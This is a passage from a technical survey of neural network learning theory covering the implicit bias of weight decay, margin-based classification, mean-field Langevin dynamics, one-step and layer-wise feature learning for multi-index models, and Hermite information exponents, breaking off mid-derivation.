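The F1 norm allows a network to concentrate on a few directions, but the function with the smallest norm doesn't always use the fewest directions. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023) give an example with three training points in the plane in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 at the points (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ), with φ below 30 degrees. The function |x₁|/cos φ fits all three points and depends on one direction. With each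 w_j scaled to length 1, the sum of its |a_j| is 2/cos φ, or 2.13 for φ = 20 degrees. Two neurons, one pointing at each of the two outer points, also fit the data, and their sum is 2. So weight decay on a two-layer network selects the function with two directions, even though a function of one direction also fits the data.

Adding linear layers changes this. Parkinson and colleagues replace the first-layer matrix W with a product of several matrices. The network can still represent the same functions, but weight decay now penalizes each factor.

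Its effect depends on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W responds to inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The cheapest way to split W into P factors gives each factor the P-th root of every singular value s, so the penalty on W is proportional to the sum of s^(2/P). Compare a matrix with singular values 3 and 0, which uses one direction, with a matrix whose singular values are both 1.5:

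| Linear layers P | Penalty for 3 and 0 | Penalty for 1.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

As P grows, s^(2/P) approaches 1 for every non-zero s, so the penalty approaches the number of directions that W uses. Parkinson and colleagues prove that the total penalty for a function approaches the dimension of its index space. In the three-point example, their bound guarantees that with eleven layers in total, the fit with the lowest total penalty has a root-mean-square slope below 0.1 along its second direction.

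In experiments on targets with 20 input variables and 1, 2 or 5 hidden directions, networks with extra linear layers needed fewer examples to get close to the lowest possible error. The number of layers was chosen on validation data. The directions along which these networks' output varied most were closer to the true ones, and the networks predicted better on inputs from a range twice as wide as the training range.

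Too many linear layers could make the network use too few directions. Almost any single direction gives every example a different projection, so some function of that direction can always fit noise-free data, though it may be very jagged. For 32 points from a target that depends on two directions and has a weight penalty of 2, Parkinson and colleagues estimated that the smallest penalty for a one-direction fit was about 288. With enough linear layers, weight decay would still favour the jagged function, though this never happened in their experiments with up to nine layers. Their theorems describe the weights with the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. When they added nonlinear layers instead of linear ones, the preference for few directions did not appear, so the result doesn't explain how ordinary deep networks behave.

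### Classification and the margin

Bach's bounds cover classification with the logistic loss, provided the F1 norm is limited. But classifiers are often trained without such a limit, and training continues after they classify every training example correctly. Many functions fit the training labels perfectly, so the generalisation error depends on which one training selects.

The label y is +1 or −1, and the network predicts it using the sign of a score f(x). The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is close to 0 when the score is large and has the right sign. The margin of an example is y·f(x), and the margin of a classifier is the smallest margin in its training set. Once every margin is positive, scaling f up always lowers the loss, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. The weights therefore keep growing, and the direction in which they grow is what matters.

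When margins are large, the loss on an example is about exp(−margin), so an example with margin 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with margin 20. Almost all the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so training raises the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the weights of a linear classifier converge in direction to the classifier with the largest possible margin for weights of a given length. This convergence is very slow, which can explain why further training helps long after the training error has reached zero.

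Scaling f up raises its margin without limit, so we can only compare margins among functions of bounded size, and the largest margin depends on how we measure that size. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, found that if both layers are trained, the classifier tends to the one with the largest margin among functions with F1 norm at most 1. If only the output layer is trained, the F2 norm replaces the F1 norm, and the result is a kernel support vector machine. Training both layers therefore produces the preference for few directions without an explicit penalty.

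The theorem for training both layers assumes an infinitely wide network, infinitely small training steps and initial neurons that cover every direction. It also assumes that the normalised distribution of the neurons converges, which Chizat and Bach leave as an open question. The proof covers the squared activation max(0, z)². For max(0, z), they need a further assumption that they consider too strong. The theorem does not bound the training time.

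To get an error bound from the F1 margin, they measure how well a few linear features separate the classes. Each projection onto r dimensions has a smallest distance between two projected examples with different labels. Δ is the largest such distance over all projections, and R is the largest length of an input. The error rate of the F1 classifier is at most about (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)/√n, ignoring some smaller terms and constants that depend on r. For the F2 classifier, they prove the same bound only with r = d.

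If a two-dimensional projection separates the classes with R/Δ = 10, the F1 bound on the number of examples is proportional to 10^5. With d = 15 and the same ratio, the F2 bound is proportional to 10^18, with a different constant. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the kernel method needs that many examples. The input length R may also grow like √d, which adds a factor of d^((r+3)/2) to the F1 bound, the same power as in Bach's regression bound. Because Δ must be positive, the theorem doesn't apply when classes overlap or labels are noisy.

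Chizat and Bach tested the prediction on data with nine clusters in a 3-by-3 grid in the first two coordinates and uniform noise in the rest. Each cluster was assigned to a class at random. They compared training both layers of a 1,000-neuron network with training only the output layer, and repeated the comparison 20 times on fresh data. Training both layers gave a lower test error, both when they varied the number of examples at d = 15 and when they varied d at 256 examples. For d = 15, Δ is at least 1/8 and R is at most 1.94, so (R/Δ)^5 can be as large as 900,000. The bound is therefore probably too loose to guarantee anything with 256 examples, but the experiment is separate evidence of the advantage.

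In a further experiment with two inputs, very large initial weights and a small step size, the network first approached the maximum-margin classifier of the kernel defined by its starting weights. After much longer training, it left that solution and approached the F1 classifier. A network in the kernel regime may therefore learn features later in training.

### The cost of finding the best fit

These guarantees concern the best fit or the limit of training, and finding either may take too long. Bach's fitting problem is convex, so no local minimum can trap an algorithm, but it has infinitely many unknowns, one weight for every possible neuron. The natural algorithm adds one neuron at a time, each time searching for the neuron whose outputs correlate most strongly with the gradient of the loss on the n examples.

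For a neuron that outputs 1 or 0, that search amounts to finding the flat boundary that misclassifies the fewest points, which is NP-hard even to approximate within any constant factor. Bach shows that the same is true of max(0, z). Drawing many random neurons in advance and then penalising their weights by absolute value would avoid the search, but it generally takes exponentially many neurons. Bach also tried replacing the search with easier convex problems. This gives polynomial-time algorithms, but the number of examples in their guarantees is exponential in d. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the good sample counts, and left open whether one exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst possible data, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for Gaussian inputs, for example.

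Mean-field Langevin dynamics is a training method with guarantees on both the number of examples it needs and its running time. It is gradient descent on a very wide two-layer network, with a little Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step. The network's output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the neurons are distributed, and a convex loss is also convex as a function of that distribution. The noise, whose strength is called the temperature, in effect adds an entropy term to the loss, which penalises concentrated distributions and makes the best distribution unique.

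*Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) proves that this training method learns multi-index models from a number of examples proportional to an effective dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension is the total variance of the inputs divided by their average variance along the hidden directions. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, it equals the input dimension d, so about d examples are enough, which is close to the minimum for any method. The link only needs a bounded slope over the range of typical inputs, so the number of examples scales the same way for z³ − 3z as for z. Polynomial-time versions of gradient descent come close to this number only for some links.

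The result also improves on the d^((r+3)/2) in Bach's bound. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, Bach's analysis allows the hidden features to be as large as √d, but the features' typical size doesn't depend on d when the inputs are centred on zero.

The curse moves from the number of examples to the computation, because the number of neurons and the number of training steps both grow exponentially with the effective dimension. The temperature has to be about one divided by the effective dimension, or the entropy term outweighs the loss, and at such a low temperature neurons can take exponentially long to escape from a poor region. With 100 equally varying inputs, the guarantee requires on the order of e^100, or 10^43, steps.

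Learning gets easier when the inputs vary mostly along the hidden directions. Suppose that one of 1,000 perpendicular directions has variance 100 and the others each have variance 0.1. The effective dimension is about 2 if the hidden direction is the one with variance 100, and about 2,000 if it is any of the others.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also show that keeping the weights on a sphere can reduce the time to a polynomial in d, if the target's neurons are spread widely enough over all directions. But that condition excludes targets with a fixed number of hidden directions.

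A network can predict well without its neurons pointing along the hidden directions, so a bound on its error doesn't show where they point. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) shows this for neurons on a sphere, Gaussian inputs and link functions that fit the network's model. At low temperature, the final distribution of neurons has a peak near each hidden direction, even though the entropy term penalises peaks. These peaks appear abruptly as the temperature falls below about 1. For some links, a hidden direction u and its opposite −u are interchangeable, so the neurons determine only the line through u.

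With N examples, the squared error is about d/N for one hidden direction and Md/N for M of them, which matches the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors. These rates apply to the distribution that the neurons reach after unlimited training.

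## How does layer-wise training find the hidden directions?

For some targets, a single gradient step on the first layer can turn every neuron towards the index space. Damian and colleagues proved this for layer-wise training, which uses gradient descent to train the first layer with the output layer frozen, then the output layer with the first layer frozen. Unlike the search for the best-fitting network, this procedure is fast, because it takes only one gradient step and one regression. With a fixed number of hidden directions, it learns a polynomial of any fixed degree p from about d² examples, while kernels need about d^p.

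### One large step, then a regression

The inputs are d independent standard Gaussian variables, and the target is a polynomial of degree p in r linear features. The network has m neurons with σ(z) = max(0, z). Each w_j starts as a random vector of length about 1, each shift b_j starts at 0, and each output weight a_j starts at +1 or −1. The neurons come in pairs with the same w_j and opposite a_j, so their outputs cancel and the network initially computes zero for every input. Training then has four steps:

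1. Remove the constant and linear parts of the labels. Compute the average label α and the average β of yx, and replace each label y with y − α − β·x. The finished predictor adds α + β·x back.
2. Take one gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay. The new w_j is w_j − η(G_j + λw_j), where G_j is the gradient of the loss for neuron j, the learning rate η is about √d, and λ = 1/η. Since ηλ = 1, the weight decay cancels the old w_j exactly and leaves −ηG_j.
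3. Redraw every shift b_j from a standard Gaussian.
4. Freeze the first layer and run gradient descent on the output weights a_j, again with weight decay. This amounts to ridge regression on the outputs of the neurons.

None of these steps uses r or the hidden directions.

### Why the gradient lies in the index space

The network's output is zero at the start, so its error on each example is simply minus the label. With unlimited data, the gradient for neuron j is

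G_j = −2a_j·E[y·x·s(w_j·x)],

where s(z) is the slope of max(0, z), which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Each neuron therefore averages yx over the half of the inputs that activate it.

The straight line closest to s(z), for a standard Gaussian z, is 1/2 + z/√(2π). Rescaling w_j to length 1 doesn't change which inputs activate the neuron, so we can put w_j·x into this line and get

E[y·x·s(w_j·x)] ≈ ½E[yx] + (1/√(2π))·E[yxxᵀ]w_j.

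Removing the linear part of the labels made E[yx] zero. Removing the constant part made E[y] zero, so E[yxxᵀ] equals E[y(xxᵀ − I)]. This is the matrix behind principal Hessian directions, the average H of the target's second-derivative matrix, or Hessian. Therefore

G_j ≈ −(2/√(2π))·a_jHw_j,

and the new weight vector is about 0.8·ηa_jHw_j. The eigenvectors of H with non-zero eigenvalues all lie in the index space, so Hw_j lies there too, whatever w_j was.

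The approximation is good because w_j is random, so it overlaps any fixed direction by only about 1/√d. The term Hw_j contains one overlap, so its length is about 1/√d. The terms that the straight line leaves out contain at least two overlaps, so for a fixed r they are of order 1/d. They hold information about higher derivatives of the target, but Damian and colleagues estimate that isolating the k-th of these terms takes about d^k examples.

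If the linear part had stayed in the labels, the term ½E[yx] would have dominated. This term has a fixed length and is the same for every neuron apart from the factor a_j, so all the neurons would have lined up along one direction. Removing the linear part matters when the index space has more than one dimension.

### One hidden direction

Take f(x) = (u·x)² − 1, which has no constant or linear part. Its average Hessian is H = 2uuᵀ, so Hw_j = 2t_ju, where t_j = w_j·u is the neuron's initial overlap with u. Here the gradient has an exact formula, and the new weight vector is

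0.8·ηa_jt_j(2u − t_jw_j).

For d = 100, a typical t_j is 0.1 in size. With unlimited data, the neuron's overlap with u rises from 0.1 to 0.999 in size in one step. The neuron ends up near u or −u, depending on the sign of a_jt_j. With η = √d = 10, its new length is about 1.6.

This example also shows why the algorithm erases the old weights. If it kept them, the neuron's weight vector would be the sum of a vector of length 1.6 along ±u and its old random vector of length 1. Its overlap with u would be roughly 0.85, and the neuron's output would still vary with the 99 irrelevant directions.

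After the step, all the neurons point along u or −u. If every shift were zero, they would all bend at u·x = 0, and the network could produce only functions made of two straight pieces, such as |u·x|. Redrawing the shifts spreads the bends across different values of u·x. Damian and colleagues prove that neurons with random shifts can reproduce any power of u·x over a bounded range. Fitting the output layer is then ordinary curve fitting in one variable, u·x.

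With two hidden directions, u₁ and u₂, the neurons spread out within the plane that u₁ and u₂ span. For f = z₁z₂, a neuron whose initial overlaps with u₁ and u₂ are t₁ and t₂ moves to a multiple of t₂u₁ + t₁u₂. The overlaps differ between neurons, so the new weight vectors cover all directions in the plane and almost none outside it. This gives a random-features model whose features vary only within the index space, so the d^p scaling of kernel methods becomes r^p.

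### How many examples the step needs

With n examples, the gradient also contains sampling noise of length about √(d/n). The signal has length about 1/√d, so it is much larger than the noise only when n is well above d². For the target (u·x)² − 1 with d = 100 and no label noise, a typical neuron's overlap with u after the step is about 0.34 with 1,000 examples, 0.75 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 100,000.

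The method of principal Hessian directions uses the same matrix as the gradient step but finds u from about d examples. It computes the leading eigenvector, so the noise only has to be small compared with the full eigenvalue of 2. The gradient step multiplies the matrix by a random vector w_j, which shrinks the signal by a factor of √d, so it takes more examples to distinguish the signal from the noise. Bruna and Hsu describe the first gradient as revealing the principal Hessian directions. On this account, the network carries out a less data-efficient version of a classical statistical method without being programmed to.

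Damian and colleagues prove that the average absolute error, beyond what label noise makes unavoidable, becomes small once n exceeds about d²r + d·r^p. The d²r examples find the index space, and the d·r^p examples fit the polynomial within it. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 6, the two terms are 20,000 and 6,400, or about 26,000 examples, whereas kernels need about d^p = 10^12. Both figures leave out constants. The exact count for kernels is about 6! = 720 times smaller, but still more than a billion. The network needs only about r^p = 64 neurons, up to constants and logarithms.

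The number of examples needed still grows quickly with r. With ten hidden directions instead of two, the term d·r^p rises to 10^8. Even a learner that knows the index space needs about r^p examples for a general polynomial of degree p, so no method avoids this growth. The extra factor of d arises because the algorithm uses the same examples for both layers. Drawing fresh examples for the output layer reduces the total to about d²r + r^p. Damian and colleagues think that a more careful proof could remove the factor without fresh data.

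The bound also depends on how much the average Hessian's eigenvalues differ across the hidden directions. If the eigenvalues are 1 along u₁ and 0.1 along u₂, the step gives typical neurons a component along u₂ a tenth as large as the one along u₁. The output layer then needs very large weights to build a high power of z₂ from these neurons, and large weights amplify noise. This effect enters the theorem through κ = 1/(√r·|λ|), where λ is the non-zero eigenvalue with the smallest absolute value and the target is scaled to have E[f²] = 1. The full count is about d²κ²r + d·r^p·κ^(2p). If λ is 0.5 in the example with r = 2 and p = 6, then κ² is 2 and the total rises from 26,000 to about 450,000.

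Damian and colleagues tested the layer-wise algorithm with d = 10 and a single-index target of degree 4, which had half its variance in a quadratic part and half in a purely quartic part. They compared the algorithm with random features and with the kernel of a linearised network, at widths of 100 and 1,000. The two fixed-feature methods learned only the quadratic part, so their error stayed at about half the variance. The layer-wise algorithm's error fell from the full variance to nearly zero without levelling off at half. This agrees with the proof, in which the algorithm finds u from the quadratic part and the output layer then learns the whole link function at once. However, the experiment used only ten input variables and the same kind of inputs and target as the theorem.

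### The average-Hessian condition

The step finds the whole index space only if H has rank r. If its rank is lower, the vectors Hw_j all lie in a smaller subspace, and the remaining directions are lost in the noise and the higher-order terms. The table shows what the step finds for six targets, where z, z₁ and z₂ are hidden features.

| Target | Average Hessian within the index space | Directions found |
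|---|---|---|
| z² − 1 | 2 | u |
| z₁z₂ | eigenvalues 1 and −1 | both |
| z₁² + z₂³ | 2 for z₁, 0 for z₂ | only u₁ |
| z³ | 0 | none |
| Class 1 if \|z\| < 1, otherwise 0 | −0.48 | u |
| sign(z) | 0 | none |

The theorem about the final error doesn't cover the two classification targets, because they aren't polynomials, but the calculation of the first gradient does. By that calculation, the algorithm would fail on the simplest classifier, a flat boundary through the origin. It would also fail for every other odd link function, because its second derivative is also odd and averages to zero.

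The algorithm fails on z³ and sign(z) because it subtracts the linear signal from the labels before training the neurons. For both targets, this signal, the average β of yx, points along u, so an algorithm that kept it would find u easily. The link z³ − 3z gives neither a linear signal nor a Hessian signal. Damian and colleagues give evidence that without the Hessian condition, gradient methods can need about d^(p/2) examples even for a polynomial of a single feature.

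### Using the directions for another task

After the first step, the network's first layer depends on the target only through H, so the same layer can serve a second task that depends on the same directions. Damian and colleagues keep the first layer and fit a new output layer to examples of the second task. This takes about r^p new examples, regardless of the number of input variables d. For r = 2 and p = 6, that is about 64, up to constants. The first task still requires about d²r examples.

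The second task doesn't have to satisfy the Hessian condition. In one experiment the first target had a quadratic and a cubic part, and the second was the purely cubic z³ − 3z, which the algorithm can't learn from scratch. With at least d² examples of the first task, the error on the second began to fall after a handful of second-task examples. With only one or d examples of the first task, the error didn't improve until there were about d³ examples of the second, as with a kernel method.

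This resembles the common practice of taking a network trained on a large data set and refitting only its last layer on a new task. The theorem explains why that can save data if the two tasks share their linear features. If the new task depends on a direction the original task did not use, the frozen first layer contains almost no information about that direction.

### How large the step must be

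Experiments had shown that networks depart from the kernel regime mostly early in training, especially with large learning rates. This led Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, to work out what one gradient step achieves at different step sizes. They let the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of neurons grow in proportion. Their target is a single-index model whose link function has a non-zero average slope, and they keep the target's linear part in the labels.

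The leading term of the gradient is then the one that Damian and colleagues remove. Every neuron moves along nearly the same vector, the average of yx, by an amount proportional to its output weight a_j. Estimating u from this average takes about d examples instead of d², but a single step can find only one direction this way.

When n is proportional to d, a kernel without a preferred direction can't beat the best linear function of x. For the link max(0, z), that linear function leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained. Ba and colleagues ask whether taking one gradient step on the first layer and then fitting the output layer can do better.

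They scale the output weights so that a step of size η changes a neuron's component along u by about η/√m, where m is the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.01 for η = 1 and about 1 for η = 100. They prove that if η stays fixed as the network grows, then after any fixed number of such steps the trained features always give a lower error than the initial random features but can't beat the best linear function.

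After the step, neuron j's input is w_j·x = κz + ξ, where z = u·x, κ is the component of w_j along u, and ξ comes from the neuron's old random weights. Expanding σ(κz + ξ) gives a linear term proportional to κz and a curved term proportional to κ²z²/2. If κ is 0.01 and z is near 1, the curved term is about 200 times smaller than the linear one, so the output layer can recover only the linear term.

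When η grows like √m, κ no longer shrinks with the size of the network, and the curved part becomes usable. Averaging over neurons with the same κ replaces σ(κz + ξ) with its average over ξ, so the network can fit the link well if this average is close to the link for some κ. The fit is exact when the link and σ are both erf, an S-shaped function, because the average of erf(κz + ξ) over a standard Gaussian ξ is erf(κz/√3), which equals erf(z) when κ = √3. Ba and colleagues prove that in this case the error falls in proportion to d/n. When both functions are tanh, the trained network also beats the linear limit, given enough examples per input variable. For other pairs, the average may match the link poorly, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation will usually take more than one step.

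Later work examined step sizes between these two. In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023), Moniri, Lee and colleagues let the learning rate grow with the number of examples. The trained features then contain several separate components, each matching a polynomial of a different degree, whereas a constant rate produces only the linear one. According to *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), untrained random features behave like a linear function of the input in this setting. After a large step, they become non-linear along the learned direction, and a larger component in that direction generally lowers test error.

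### Training the first layer for many steps

Bietti, Bruna and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, train a network in which all neurons share one weight vector θ of length 1. The neurons differ only in their random shifts and signs, which stay fixed during training. Training therefore has to find the direction θ and the output weights that shape the curve along it.

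The loss on unlimited data depends on θ only through its overlap with u. Bietti and colleagues prove that, with enough neurons, the loss has critical points (places where gradient descent can stop) only where θ is u or −u, or is perpendicular to u. The number of neurons needed doesn't grow with d. Gradient descent can stall early in training, because a random start is almost perpendicular to u and the loss there is nearly flat.

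How flat the loss is near a random start depends on the information exponent s, the degree of the first non-constant term in the link's Hermite expansion. It is 1 for a link with non-zero average slope, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z. For s of at least 3, about d^s examples are enough to find u, so the method also works for odd links without a linear part, where the one-step algorithm fails. For z³ − 3z, this means about d³ examples, which is no better than a kernel method. The method has an advantage when the link also has higher-degree terms, because the number of examples a kernel method needs depends on the highest degree in the link, while the number this method needs depends on the lowest non-constant degree.

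The training has three phases. Gradient descent first moves only θ, with a small fraction of the neurons active. It then trains θ and the output weights together, and finally refits the output weights on fresh data with a weaker penalty. After the last phase, the error from estimating the curve shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on d. This guarantee holds with probability just under one half, so a user might have to try several random starts.

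Weight decay can also remove the irrelevant directions gradually. In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) study online training, where each gradient step uses one new example. The neurons can point in different directions, and the target can be any multi-index model with a sufficiently smooth link.

The proof also starts from Stein's lemma. Both the network and the target depend on the Gaussian input only through the sums w_j·x and u_i·x, so the average gradient for each neuron is a weighted sum of the current weight vectors and the hidden directions. This average gradient can only rescale and mix the part of the weights outside the index space, and strong enough weight decay shrinks that part at every step. After T examples, the average size of that part per neuron is about √(d/T), so the number of examples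 needed is proportional to d. The result for max(0, z) covers the logistic loss, and so includes classification.

In an experiment with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, the weight vectors converged to the hidden line when training used weight decay, but not without it. Convergence to the line doesn't prove that the network has learned, because weight vectors that shrink to zero also converge to it. If the weight decay is too strong, the network underfits.

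Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues therefore prove separately that a network with σ(z) = max(0, z) learns single-index targets with an increasing or decreasing link from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even for a polynomial link such as z³, on which the algorithm of Damian and colleagues fails. For this result, all neurons start with the same weights, so the whole layer acts as a single neuron during the first phase.

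| Scheme | Training of the first layer | Targets it learns | Examples, constants and logarithms dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damian and colleagues | One large step that erases the old weights | Polynomials of r features whose average Hessian has rank r | d²r + d·r^p |
| Ba and colleagues | One large step that keeps the old weights | Single-index models with non-zero average slope, if σ suits the link | d |
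| Bietti and colleagues | Many steps on one shared direction | Single-index models with smooth links | d^s for s ≥ 3 |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | Many steps with weight decay, one new example each | Single-index models with monotone links | d |

### What the proofs need and practitioners leave out

Practitioners usually train all layers at the same time. Freezing the output layer while the first layer trains makes the mathematics tractable, because the first layer's gradient then depends on fixed, known output weights, and fitting the output layer afterward is an ordinary regression. When both layers train together, each one's gradient depends on how the other has changed. Bietti and colleagues found that the output weights and the direction may interfere with each other early in training. Their simple analysis of joint training from the start requires d^(2s) examples instead of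 d^s.

The single giant step in the schemes of Damian and Ba has a similar purpose. Before training, the weights are independent of the data, so Stein's lemma and Hermite expansions give the gradient almost exactly. After one step the weights depend on the examples, so the gradient on those same examples no longer has such a simple formula. Online training avoids this problem by using a new example at every step, but practitioners normally train on the same data many times.

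Training the output layer on separate data solves the same problem of dependence. Ba and colleagues need this for their proofs and compare it to training a representation on one data set and using it on another. Bietti and colleagues say they use fresh data in the last phase for technical reasons and that it may be unnecessary in practice. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues reuse the first layer's examples and still need only about d of them.

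Practitioners use weight decay, but not at a strength that erases the weights in one step. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues list the large weight decay in their theorem as a limitation, and point out that any positive amount is enough in linear regression. Practitioners also don't redraw the shifts halfway through training. The one-step algorithm must redraw them because its neurons would otherwise all bend at the same place, whereas ordinary training can move the shifts gradually along with the other weights.

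These devices remain common in recent theory. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues analysed in 2025 trains the first layer for several steps on one data set. It then redraws the shifts, resets the output weights and fits those weights on a second data set. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) extends layer-wise analysis to deeper networks and lists training the layers separately as a limitation. It also gives a reason to expect joint training to need less data. A layer-wise method uses examples to perfect its lower layers, while joint training can use a feature as soon as it is good enough to help the layers above.

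## How many examples does gradient descent need to find one direction?

If gradient descent uses each example only once, the number of examples it needs to find a hidden direction u depends on the link function and can grow like d², d³ or a higher power of d. If it takes two steps on the same examples, about d examples are enough for any polynomial link, which is close to the fewest any method could use. Some non-polynomial links remain hard even then. These results all assume standard Gaussian inputs.

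### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

The average of yx finds u when the link's first derivative has a non-zero average, and the average of y(xxᵀ − I) finds it when the second derivative does. Hermite polynomials continue this sequence to every degree. After He₀(z) = 1, the next four are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Each one is z times the previous one, minus the derivative of the previous one. For a standard Gaussian z, any two different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and the average of He_j(z)² is j!. Dividing He_j by √(j!) gives a polynomial h_j whose average square is 1. Any link g for which E[g(z)²] is finite can then be written as

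g(z) = α₀ + α₁h₁(z) + α₂h₂(z) + …, with α_j = E[g(z)h_j(z)].

This sum is the Hermite expansion of g. Degree j contributes α_j² to the variance of g. Applying Stein's lemma j times shows that α_j is the average j-th derivative of g, divided by √(j!).

The information exponent p is the smallest j ≥ 1 with α_j ≠ 0. From here on, q is the degree of a polynomial link.

| Link | Information exponent p |
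|---|---|
| z, max(0, z), sign(z), z³ | 1 |
| z² − 1, \|z\|, class 1 if \|z\| < 1 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 |

The link z³ has exponent 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, and the second part is linear.

An exponent above 1 requires the link's positive and negative slopes to cancel exactly. The link z³ − 2.9z has exponent 1, but its average slope is only 0.1, so the average of yx needs about 600d examples to rise above its sampling noise. The exponent describes how the number of examples needed grows with d for a fixed link, so at a particular d, a link with a tiny low-degree part can behave like one that has none. The cancellation also depends on the inputs being centred at zero, and random shifts of the inputs remove it.

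### The loss near a random start

The simplest case is a single neuron g(θ·x) that already has the correct link, so that training only has to turn its weight vector θ, of length 1, towards u. Let m = θ·u be the overlap. Then z = u·x and z̃ = θ·x are two standard Gaussian variables with correlation m, and the average squared error without label noise is

L = E[(g(z̃) − g(z))²] = 2E[g(z)²] − 2E[g(z)g(z̃)].

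Expanding g in Hermite polynomials turns the last term into a sum of averages E[h_i(z)h_j(z̃)]. A generating function gives all of them at once. The power series of exp(tz − t²/2) in t has coefficients He_j(z)/j!. Since sz + tz̃ is Gaussian with variance s² + t² + 2stm,

E[exp(sz − s²/2)·exp(tz̃ − t²/2)] = exp(stm).

The right-hand side contains only terms in which s and t have the same power, so E[h_i(z)h_j(z̃)] is 0 when i and j differ. Matching the remaining terms gives E[h_j(z)h_j(z̃)] = m^j. Therefore

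L(m) = 2[α₁²(1 − m) + α₂²(1 − m²) + α₃²(1 − m³) + …].

The loss depends on the d entries of θ only through m. When m > 0, the loss decreases steadily as m rises to 1, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum on the way.

Learning is hardest at the start, where m is only about 1/√d. If z³ − 3z is scaled to variance 1, the loss is L(m) = 2(1 − m³). For d = 10,000, a typical start has m = 0.01 and a loss of 1.999998, compared with 2 when θ is perpendicular to u. The size of the slope there is 6m² = 0.0006, compared with 6 near the solution. In general, the slope near the start is proportional to m^(p−1), which is about d^(−(p−1)/2). For p ≥ 2 the slope is zero at m = 0, so the directions perpendicular to u form a saddle, and Bruna and Hsu point out that a random start lies very close to it.

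For odd p, the sign of the starting overlap matters too. With z³ − 3z and m = −0.01, gradient descent pushes m up towards 0, where it stalls. Half of random starts have the wrong sign. A network with many neurons is less affected, because about half of its neurons start with the correct sign.

The neurons of an ordinary network don't have the correct link. If σ has Hermite coefficients β_j, the correlation between neuron and target is the sum of α_jβ_jm^j over j, so degree p contributes only if β_p isn't zero. For max(0, z + b), β₃ is proportional to b·exp(−b²/2), which is 0 when the shift b is 0. Such a neuron without a shift therefore has no correlation with z³ − 3z at any angle, which is another reason to give the neurons random shifts.

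### From the slope to a number of examples

The gradient measured from n examples differs from the true gradient by a vector of length about √(d/n). This noise is well below the slope of d^(−(p−1)/2) only when n is well above d^p, the number of examples that Bietti and colleagues proved for their network.

That requirement is too strict, because noise perpendicular to u mostly cancels over many steps. Single-pass training, which uses a new example at every step, makes use of this. A gradient from one example has a length of about √d and points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. Suppose a step of size η adds this gradient to θ and rescales θ to length 1. Leaving out constants, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, describe two effects on the overlap:

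- the signal raises m by ηm^(p−1);
- the rescaling lowers m by η²d·m/2.

The signal outweighs the noise only if the step size η is below about m^(p−2)/d, which is d^(−p/2) at the start, when m = 1/√d. At that step size, doubling m takes about m^(−(p−2))/η = d^((p−2)/2)·d^(p/2) = d^(p−1) steps.

For p = 3, each doubling of the overlap takes half as many steps as the one before, so gradient descent spends about half of its search raising the overlap from 1/√d to 2/√d. For p = 2, every doubling takes about d steps. Reaching a constant overlap takes about ½log₂d doublings, so the total is about d·log d steps. For p = 1, the total is about d. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved the d^(p−1) count for p above 2 in 2021, with a precise analysis of the noise along the path.

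A method called landscape smoothing lowers the count to d^(p/2). Bruna and Hsu compare it to an older trick for arrays of numbers, the partial trace, which is easiest to see for z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The fourth-order average for this link is an array of d⁴ numbers, in which the entry (i, j, k, l) is u_iu_ju_ku_l times 24, plus noise. Adding up the entries with k = l gives 24u_iu_j, because the squares of the entries of u add up to 1. The signal keeps its full size, while the noise partly cancels in the sum. The result is a d-by-d matrix that can be computed without ever storing the large array, as the average of

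y·[(|x|² − d − 4)xxᵀ − (|x|² − d − 2)I].

This matrix has expectation 24uuᵀ, so its leading eigenvector estimates u. The factor |x|² − d is typically about √(2d) in size, which makes the noise about √d times larger than in the principal Hessian matrix. Principal Hessian directions need about d examples on a link that suits them, so this method needs about d² on the quartic link. Single-pass training needs d³ on the same link.

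Smoothing has a similar effect during training. Averaging the loss over random perturbations of θ cancels part of the noise and leaves a slope towards u.

### The limit for methods that only correlate

No fast method can find the direction with fewer than d^(p/2) examples if it uses the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input. Theorists model such a method as a learner that makes correlational statistical queries. Each query returns the average E[φ(x)y], for a function φ that the learner chooses, with an error of up to τ.

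Gradient descent on the squared loss seems to fit this description. The average gradient is

−2E[y·∇f(x)] + 2E[f(x)·∇f(x)],

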